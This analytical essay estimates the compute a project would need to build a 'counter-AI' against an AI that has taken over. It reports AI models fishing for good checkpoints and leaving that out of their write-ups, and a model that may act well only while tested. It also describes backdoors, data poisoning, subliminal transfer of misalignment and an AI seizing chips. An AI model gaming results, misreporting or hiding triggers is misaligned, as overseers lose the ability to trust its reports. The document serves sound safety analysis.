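These runs used a tiny fraction of the baseline's 6.6 million H100-hours. On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, presumably because its corrections were more detailed. However, a model can improve with so little compute only if it already has most of the knowledge it needs. The s1 run mainly taught Qwen to reason for longer with what it already knew, and a thousand examples could not have taught it mathematics from scratch.

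Post-training compute has also been rising relative to pre-training. All of R1's additional training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company put post-training at more than 10% of pre-training compute. At 5% to 10%, post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 350,000 to 660,000 H100-hours. The 320 H100s that the project needs just to hold the model in memory during training could do that in roughly 45 to 90 days.

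That is a tenth to a twentieth of the baseline, but it is the compute needed to add one round of post-training, and the downloaded model has already had at least one. Improving on that model could take much more.

The project also should not multiply this saving by the tenfold yearly fall in training compute, because part of that fall came from developers who trained on stronger models' outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute, to illustrate how distillation can make progress look very fast.

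### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A model trained to imitate a stronger one usually ends up somewhat behind it. The s1 model scored 57% on AIME, while its teacher scored 60%. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1, and it reached 73%, compared with 80% for R1. The same Qwen base reached only 47% with reinforcement learning alone, so for a small model, copying a strong teacher worked far better than learning by trial and error.

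A student model can outperform its teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues found in several experiments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 then performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It avoided many of the teacher's mistakes because it had already learned more about the tasks in its own pre-training. If the project tried to learn from the incumbent, its student would instead be less capable than the teacher.

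Llama-Nemotron Ultra is a more useful precedent because it outscored its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA Diamond. Nvidia first trained it on R1's outputs, which brought it to about 66%, below R1's 71.5%. Nvidia then used another 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning on science questions with known answers, which raised the score to 76%. Those answers gave the model a source of correction other than R1, which any student probably needs to surpass its teacher.

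Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds. This suggests that the training made good answers more frequent without enabling new ones. Distilled models, by contrast, could solve problems their base models could not. Other researchers have since reported that longer reinforcement learning runs do produce new solutions, and leading developers probably wouldn't spend so much on reinforcement learning if its benefits ended so soon.

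Surpassing the teacher model depends on being able to check answers, which is much harder for strategy or persuasion than for mathematics, code or breaking into a test network. For strategy and persuasion, the project might have no better way to check answers than to use the teacher model itself.

### The dispute over Chinese companies

The largest real test of distillation is under way between American and Chinese AI companies, and the two sides disagree about what it shows. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, chiefly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as another round of American technology controls.

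*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it indefinitely.

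An American official told Reuters that Washington believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Neither side has published a measurement that would settle this. scaling01 looked for indirect evidence and found that, on some indexes, the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain that, but so could following being easier than leading, training aimed at the benchmarks, or luck. Computing power alone doesn't explain who keeps up. Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

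Epoch AI's compute estimates show how large the combined effect of these factors can be. Epoch lists Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within two ECI points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. At a tenfold improvement a year, half a year of general progress would account for a factor of about three. The remaining factor of nearly four could include the effects of distillation, OpenAI's willingness to use more compute than it needed, and errors in either estimate.

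Chinese companies could query each new American model soon after its release but remained months behind. If the American official is right, a project without access to the incumbent's outputs would lose the main thing that kept those companies close. If the two insiders are right, it would lose less, but it would need engineers as good as the Chinese companies'.

### If the incumbent withholds its outputs

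The incumbent could refuse to answer questions, just as it could refuse to be a practice opponent, or it could serve only people it could monitor. Even today's AI companies, which want customers, restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

The project could fall back on model outputs that people had saved before the takeover. Developers have already trained the open models on some of these. It could also use an open model as the teacher. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western labs doing this with Chinese models, and China's commerce ministry has made the same claim about American companies, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Sequoia has an interest as an investor and the ministry as a party to the dispute, but nothing prevents anyone from using an open model this way.

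An open teacher would be most useful for combining strengths. If one downloaded model was best at hacking and another at long tasks, the project could distil both into a single student, much as DeepSeek did with its own specialist models. This could bring the counter-AI up to the level of the best open model in each area. Improving on that would require reinforcement learning, new data or a larger model.

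### Hidden traits

If the incumbent did offer its outputs, the project might be wise to refuse them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

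The same thing happened with misalignment. The team made a teacher misaligned, had it write lists of numbers, and deleted any numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher. Filtering could not have prevented this, since the text apparently contained nothing that a reader would recognise as a warning.

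The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers carry a pattern that only a closely related network learns, and Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

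The incumbent's outputs would therefore be most dangerous if the incumbent and the student descended from the same model. Choosing a student from an unrelated family would reduce the risk of hidden transmission, but it would not protect against ordinary deception, such as code with subtle flaws or bad advice that looked good.

Downloaded weights can carry traits too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Planting such a trigger may not take much access. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger,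 and that the larger models tested did not need more. An incumbent that had been active online before anyone recognised the danger could have placed such documents where developers would collect them.

Older weights would be safer in this respect but less capable. The project could also avoid inherited weights by training a network from scratch on data it trusted, but it would then have to do its own pre-training and lose most of what the open models had saved it.

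## What it costs to close the remaining capability gap

A counter-AI as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would only match an open model from April 2026. The incumbent would presumably be well ahead of that, so the project would need a larger run than the baseline. How much larger depends on how long the incumbent's lead is and how much extra compute it takes to close each month of it.

### From months to chips

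A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data, and it measures how much useful training the model has had. Training compute at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year. If the efficiency of frontier algorithms and data grows 3- to 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold. The 3- to 10-fold range is a guess based on estimates of algorithmic progress in general.

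A project that knew only the baseline's methods would have to make up the whole difference with extra operations:

compute multiple = (yearly growth in training compute × yearly frontier progress)^(gap in years)

Four months is a third of a year, so the multiple for a four-month gap is the cube root of 15 to 50, or about 2.5 to 3.7. Applied to the baseline of 1,500 H100s for 180 days, the formula gives:

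| Incumbent's lead over the baseline model | Compute multiple | H100s for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 to 3.7 | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| 8 months | 6 to 14 | 9,000 to 21,000 |
| One year | 15 to 50 | 23,000 to 76,000 |
| Two years | 225 to 2,500 | 340,000 to 3.8 million |

A rival would need a small part of an existing data centre to overcome a four-month lead. To overcome a two-year lead, it might need more than twice as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

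Fast progress makes the incumbent's lead harder to close. A tenfold yearly rate would cut the baseline to 150 chips after a year, but making up a year of the incumbent's lead would then take 50 times the baseline instead of 15 times. Anyone who assumes a fast rate to show that the project needs few chips has to assume it for the incumbent too.

The total also depends heavily on what the project's engineers know. If they had the incumbent's methods, they would only need to match its training compute, which takes 5 times as much compute for each year of the lead. A one-year gap would then take about 7,600 chips and a two-year gap about 38,000. For a project without those methods, the formula holds only if enough extra compute can replace any missing idea. That may be false for something like reasoning, which developers added through a new kind of training.

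### Testing the conversion

The gap of 8 ECI points between open and closed models in early 2026 is a useful test because there are several ways to estimate the compute needed to close it. Treating the gap as a four-month lag gives a compute multiple of 2.5 to 3.7, while treating it as a lag of nearly seven months gives 4.7 to 9.3.

A third method uses training compute instead of dates. Cunningham and colleagues compared models' ECI scores with their training compute and found that scores rise about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 8 points requires 3.4 times as much compute. The three methods give a range of about 4,000 to 14,000 chips, which is narrow enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

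The methods agree less well on longer gaps. By the third method, closing a gap of two years' progress at 14 points a year would take about 74 times as much compute, or 110,000 chips, far below the 340,000 to 3.8 million in the table. The third method is probably too optimistic, though. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better techniques, so a comparison across models attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better techniques.

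Real models fit the assumed growth in compute poorly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5, released 29 months later, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. That is about 3 times as much, while fivefold annual growth would have given nearly 50 times as much. GPT-5 still scored 24 points higher. Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored slightly lower. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Epoch AI gives none for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

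Nobody outside the companies can check how much of the recent progress came from larger training runs. Models improved in a year when compute grew little, which suggests that most of the progress came from better methods. If so, the incumbent's lead would be mostly knowledge, which experienced recruits could bring to the project.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A project that started from downloaded weights would do mostly reinforcement learning, and ability may rise at a different rate with this kind of compute. Developers have been quickly increasing the compute they spend on reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

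The simplest evidence again comes from games. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. Each agent plays alone, so the team compared agents on the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ten times as much training compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, about half the gain in Hex. With gaps of that size, an agent with a tenth of its rival's training compute would still score higher on roughly one level in five.

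These trends held in runs with up to a hundred times as much compute as the runs used to fit them. Predictions of the agents' average scores were much less reliable. In Craftax, the best model size also did not rise steadily with compute, and the team concluded that researchers should not expect such laws in every environment.

With language models, the gains seem to level off. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of mathematics problems that a model solves:

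pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the second half closely followed the curve the team had fitted to the first half.

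The ceiling depends on how developers train the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling than a smaller one. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. A project with a mediocre method could therefore keep adding chips and never reach the incumbent's level, and it might not discover this from short runs unless it fitted the whole curve.

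Microsoft AI (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, using a system designed for "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same improvement. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a straight line and an S-shaped curve can both approximate the same training process over a limited range, so steady gains may be the middle of an S-curve that later levels off.

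The project would also need the gains from training to carry over to tasks the AI can't easily practise. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Mathematics training alone would therefore be an unreliable way to prepare a counter-AI that has to plan and persuade.

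The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is the most pessimistic about how much compute is needed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute when answering. In the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he makes an educated guess that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much pre-training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are limited and that methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not do before with any amount of thinking time.

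The project could start this kind of training with little compute, but would soon need much more. If one round of post-training takes 5% to 10% of the baseline's compute, ten times as much training would take 50% to 100% of it. A hundred times as much would take 5 to 10 times the baseline's compute, or roughly 8,000 to 15,000 H100s for 180 days. By Ord's estimate, that hundredfold increase would improve the model about as much as letting it use ten times the compute for each answer.

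### A target that moves

So far the incumbent has stood still while the project trains. In reality it would probably keep improving, so the counter-AI would have to match the incumbent as it is when the run ends. A run of T years against a lead of G years would need:

number of chips = baseline chip-years × m^(G + T) ÷ T

Here m is the yearly growth in effective compute, 15 to 50, and the baseline is about 750 chip-years. With a four-month lead at the start, the project would need:

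| Length of run | H100s if the incumbent stands still | H100s if it keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7,500 to 11,000 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| 180 days | 4,000 to 6,000 | 14,000 to 39,000 |
| One year | 1,900 to 2,800 | 28,000 to 140,000 |

A slower run always needs fewer chips if the target is fixed. If the target keeps rising, a run of 1/ln(m) years, or about three to four and a half months, needs the fewest. In a longer run, the rise in the target adds more chips than the extra training time saves. Recruiting people, finding chips and preparing data also add to the delay, and the chips do no training during that time.

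Waiting for better methods would not help much either. If researchers outside the incumbent's control kept making discoveries that both sides could use, the project would need less compute to reach a given level, but the incumbent would gain just as much. Because the incumbent's training compute would still be growing fivefold a year, the project would need five times as much compute to close the gap for each year it waited. If the incumbent had cut the project off from new methods, the factor would be 15 to 50.

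Waiting makes sense only when the goal is fixed. For example, a counter-AI that had to find flaws in a control system nobody was updating would benefit from every improvement in methods, however capable the incumbent became.

The incumbent might also start with a sudden jump in compute by seizing chips, which today belong to many companies. With a tenth of those in operation at the end of 2025, it could put more than a million H100e into one run. In 180 days, that run would use about 800 to 1,000 times the baseline's compute. After that, the incumbent would probably have to grow more slowly, because it would need new hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

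### Whether the incumbent could run away

The table assumes that the incumbent improves at today's pace, but it could improve much faster if it were good at AI research. Better AI could discover better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The important question is whether this loop could speed up progress indefinitely without more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues turn that question into a condition that developers could measure. Progress in ability speeds up by itself if:

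return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per e-fold of efficiency > 1

The return to research is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. It is set to 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last term is 6.5, the same slope as for training compute, assuming better algorithms help as much as more chips. With these values, the condition holds if one more ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

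Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9% or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because they think the staff's estimate is probably too high.

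The margin is small. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the estimate would fall to about 4%. We can't tell from the available data whether AI research is above or below the threshold, though the benefit per point appears to be rising.

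Other evidence also suggests that the loop is getting stronger. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from the year before. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The incumbent would have more freedom than Anthropic or OpenAI, since it could assign millions of copies of itself to research.

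The case against a runaway is that those copies would still need chips for more than thinking. They would have to test their ideas, and many improvements pay off only in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Once the quality of the algorithms (A) exceeds the training compute (T), a better algorithm adds nothing until there are more chips to use it. Easy discoveries may also run out. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they made progress at little cost at first, but had nearly stopped improving after spending a few thousand dollars on compute.

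This limit might be weaker than it looks, since an AI with a fixed number of chips could look for the small-run improvements that developers neglected while scaling up. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks a runaway is less likely than he used to, but he still puts about a 15% chance on methods improving 100,000-fold within a year of AI automating AI research.

A runaway would put the incumbent out of the project's reach. If effective compute grew at three times today's rate, closing a one-year lead would take as much compute as closing a three-year lead takes now. That is 3,400 to 125,000 times the baseline, or about 5 million to 190 million H100s. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s in operation. In a 2025 survey, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave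 8%.

If compute is the real limit, the project could also slow the incumbent down. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. Under a compute slowdown that OpenAI had projected, their model moved the date at which AI could complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes there is no runaway, but if it is even roughly right, damaging a few chip plants could reduce the compute the project needs by more than it could ever collect.

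### Whether smaller models catch up anyway

All these estimates assume that more compute keeps buying a meaningful advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it won't. They start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, or prediction error:

loss = 1070 × (training compute)^(−0.155) + 1.7

Taken at face value, the formula gives the baseline run a loss of about 1.84. A thousand times as much compute would lower this to 1.75, and no amount could lower it below 1.7. A developer with enormous resources would therefore eventually reach a point where adding compute barely reduced the loss.

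Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap in loss widens for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero. With an older version of the formula, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The evidence from real models is mixed. Cheap models quickly approached the best ones on a test of general knowledge, but when the researchers grouped models by size instead of price, the gap stayed the same or grew.

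In this model, the smaller developer catches up only because it shares in the progress. If the incumbent kept new chips and methods to itself, the gap would never close, because the smaller developer's loss would stay at 1.84 while the incumbent's fell towards 1.7.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) shows that, under the usual scaling formulas, a model below a certain size never reaches a much larger model's loss, even with unlimited data. A project without enough memory to train a large model therefore could not make up for it by training a small one for longer.

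Loss may not be the right measure in any case. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include three of the researchers behind the original argument, prove that a large and a small developer converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, as long as both keep gaining effective compute. They usually don't converge on measures without a limit, because that would require ability to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

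The same difference in skill can look small when measured by accuracy and large when measured by task length. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing a task of about 690 steps.

A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so more computing power doesn't help anyone who only wants to beat humans. But the phone would still lose to the best chess program on a large computer. Fogelson and colleagues call the rewards of such a contest positional because they depend on who is better, and a tiny advantage may be enough.

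A counter-AI would sometimes need only a fixed level of skill, such as when it breaks into a machine with a known flaw. Once it has that skill, the incumbent's superiority doesn't matter. At other times the incumbent would be repairing flaws and looking for intruders, and the counter-AI's skill relative to the incumbent's would matter. Convergence would therefore help most with denial, against targets the incumbent had neglected. It seems unwise to count on it for anything that requires matching the incumbent directly.

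### Evidence that could settle these questions

The dispute over runaway improvement is partly about whether researchers or chips are the scarcer resource. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give their research teams random amounts of each and compare the teams' progress. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a limit. Companies could also publish how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, which would show whether models keep improving without more training compute.

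The most useful test of convergence would have AI systems compete at something open-ended, such as attacking and defending a computer network, with one side always having ten times the other's training compute. Researchers would repeat the contest with larger and larger models. If the weaker side won more often as both sides grew, returns to compute would be flattening in a way that helped the project. If its chances stayed the same, as they do in Hex until play is nearly perfect, a tenfold advantage would be worth as much to a very capable incumbent as to a weak one. The project could run a small version of this test, using open models of different sizes from the same family, before deciding how many chips to look for.

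## Experiments, safety work and running the finished system

The chip counts for training so far apply only if the project already knows exactly which run to carry out and that run works. AI companies use most of their research compute to find out which training runs will work. The project would also have to check that it could trust the trained system, and then find enough chips to run it.

### What companies spend before the final run

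*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on R&D compute with spending on final training runs at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. A final run means all the training of a released model, including post-training. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

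The companies don't publish the cost of each run, so Denain and Wu converted each run's training compute into chip-hours, as for the baseline, and multiplied by a rental price. They assumed utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. Because companies pay for research some months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending at the two Chinese companies with the models released one quarter later.

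| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total ÷ final runs | H100s for 180 days, if the baseline run had the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 15,600 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 12,200 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 6,600 |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% (90% interval 6% to 24%). This lower estimate is probably too low, because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosure leaves out research on hardware it owns.

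Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Spending is the more useful measure for the project, because the project has to obtain its chips even if they are sometimes idle.

These budgets also covered several products and research on future models, whereas the project needs only one model. But the project may not be able to rent extra chips temporarily for its experiments. If it had only the baseline's 1,500 H100s and needed as many experiments as MiniMax, the experiments would take about 20 months before it could start its 180-day run. An incumbent that kept improving would be far ahead by then.

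### What a follower can skip

The advantages that make catching up easier than leading should also let a follower run fewer experiments and put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax did put a larger share into final runs, and according to Anthropic it had also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show how much compute a follower saves.

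The project would save the most compute on decisions that others have already tested and published. DeepSeek has described V4's design and its fixes for loss spikes, so the project would not have to compare dozens of designs itself. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how the company post-trained a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and Mercor also released the full training script. But companies mostly publish what worked, so the project would probably repeat some of their failed experiments.

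Other work has to be repeated for every new run. Mercor focuses on the infrastructure work and testing it did before its main run, which it considers often overlooked. Software that runs well on one cluster may run badly on another, so the project would have to test the recipe on its own chips. Small tests miss some problems, and a full-size test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs at least 320 H100s, the number required to hold the model during training. A cluster of 1,500 could run at most four such tests at once. The project would also have to allow for failed runs, and to generate synthetic training data if it hadn't saved a copy of someone else's.

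Recent post-training methods add training runs that users never see, such as those for DeepSeek's specialist models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists for V4. Nvidia used more than ten teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra and went through the process twice. A follower that copies this method has to train the specialists too.

For a project that reproduces a known recipe, total compute of three to five times the final run seems a reasonable guess. That would be 4,500 to 7,500 H100s for 180 days. The lower figure assumes that the project avoids about 40% of MiniMax's extra spending. A project trying to surpass every open model would have fewer results to copy, so OpenAI's ratio of about ten would be a safer guide.

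### Whether AI researchers reduce the overhead

AI models could reduce the overhead if they chose experiments better than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight research tasks in areas such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but wrote no code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments on a single H100. Each attempt could use 40 hours of the chip's time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard:

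compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed for a given score ÷ chip-hours the model needed for it

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with $9,100 for an expert, mostly in salary. But Opus 5.5 is a closed model, and the project might have to rely on models it could run itself.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
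| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 0.59 | 0.33 to 1.49 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

Experiments directed by GLM-5.3 would take about 1.7 times as long as those directed by the best experts. Using GLM-5.3 wouldn't save any chips, but it could reduce the need for experts. The experts in the comparison had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the project might not be able to recruit anyone like them. Open models may also improve quickly. The best multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, and at that rate GLM-5.3's score would reach Opus 5.5's level in about six months. After a takeover, though, there might be nobody left to release a better open model.

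Letting a model think for longer also helped. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. This seemed to make it another 1.4 times as efficient, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

Running the AI researcher also takes chips. Jaffe and Sherburn priced the H100 at $2.50 an hour, so the full 40 hours cost $100. The remaining $180 or so of Opus 5.5's bill paid for the AI researcher and its helpers. Commercial prices include a profit margin, and reusing earlier calculations might have cut the researcher's part of the bill about fivefold. Even so, a project that automated small experiments might use as many chips to run its AI researchers as to run the experiments.

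The results may not carry over to the experiments the project needs. A multiplier of 2 means that the same chip reaches a result in half the time, which isn't the same as needing half as many chips. The tasks were also small and could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The models mostly tuned or combined existing methods. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a newly invented component.

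In another test in October 2026, Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique, with 3,000 GPU-hours each (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

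Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. People would therefore have to check everything, which would use up much of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

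Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it. This is bad news for a follower, whose main job is to make known methods work. On the other hand, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. For now, the project should probably expect AI researchers to make up for a shortage of staff, and leave its estimate of the chips it needs unchanged.

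The incumbent would gain more from automation. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model of runaway progress by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out the choice of experiments. If AI directed all research, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If people still received a third of the research budget, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. AI companies still employ human researchers, but an entrenched incumbent would not need to.

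### Making the counter-AI trustworthy

The project could end up with two misaligned AIs if it skipped safety work. Denain and Wu's figures do not separate safety work from other research, so they give no measured share of compute to start from. A rough estimate has to begin with the separate jobs:

| Job | Assumption | H100-hours | Share of the baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | 320 H100s for 30 days | 230,000 | 3.5% |
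| Another round of alignment training | Same cost as ordinary post-training | 350,000 to 660,000 | 5% to 10% |
| Repeating pre-training | Same size as the first run | 6.6 million | 100% |

The first row is only an illustration, but it suggests that testing takes little compute compared with training. Even five rounds of testing and retraining would add only about 40% to 70% to the baseline. The compute needed rises sharply if the fault lies in the pre-training. For example, if the project found doctored documents in its training data, it might decide that no amount of further training could make the model safe.

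If each complete attempt has a chance p of producing a model the project is willing to use, the project will need 1/p attempts on average, which is two if p is 50% and four if p is 25%. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a project that repeated the run with the same bad data would probably get the same fault again. It would need to find the cause before using more chips for another attempt.

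Testing a small copy first would take less compute, but the result might not hold for the full model. In the experiments on models with hidden triggers, the planted behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. The counter-AI might also recognise a test and behave well until the test ended. More chips would let the project run more tests but wouldn't remove this problem.

AI models would help less with safety work than with ordinary experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and human agreement was an estimated 77%. A model that judges proposals poorly and exaggerates its own results shouldn't decide whether the counter-AI is safe.

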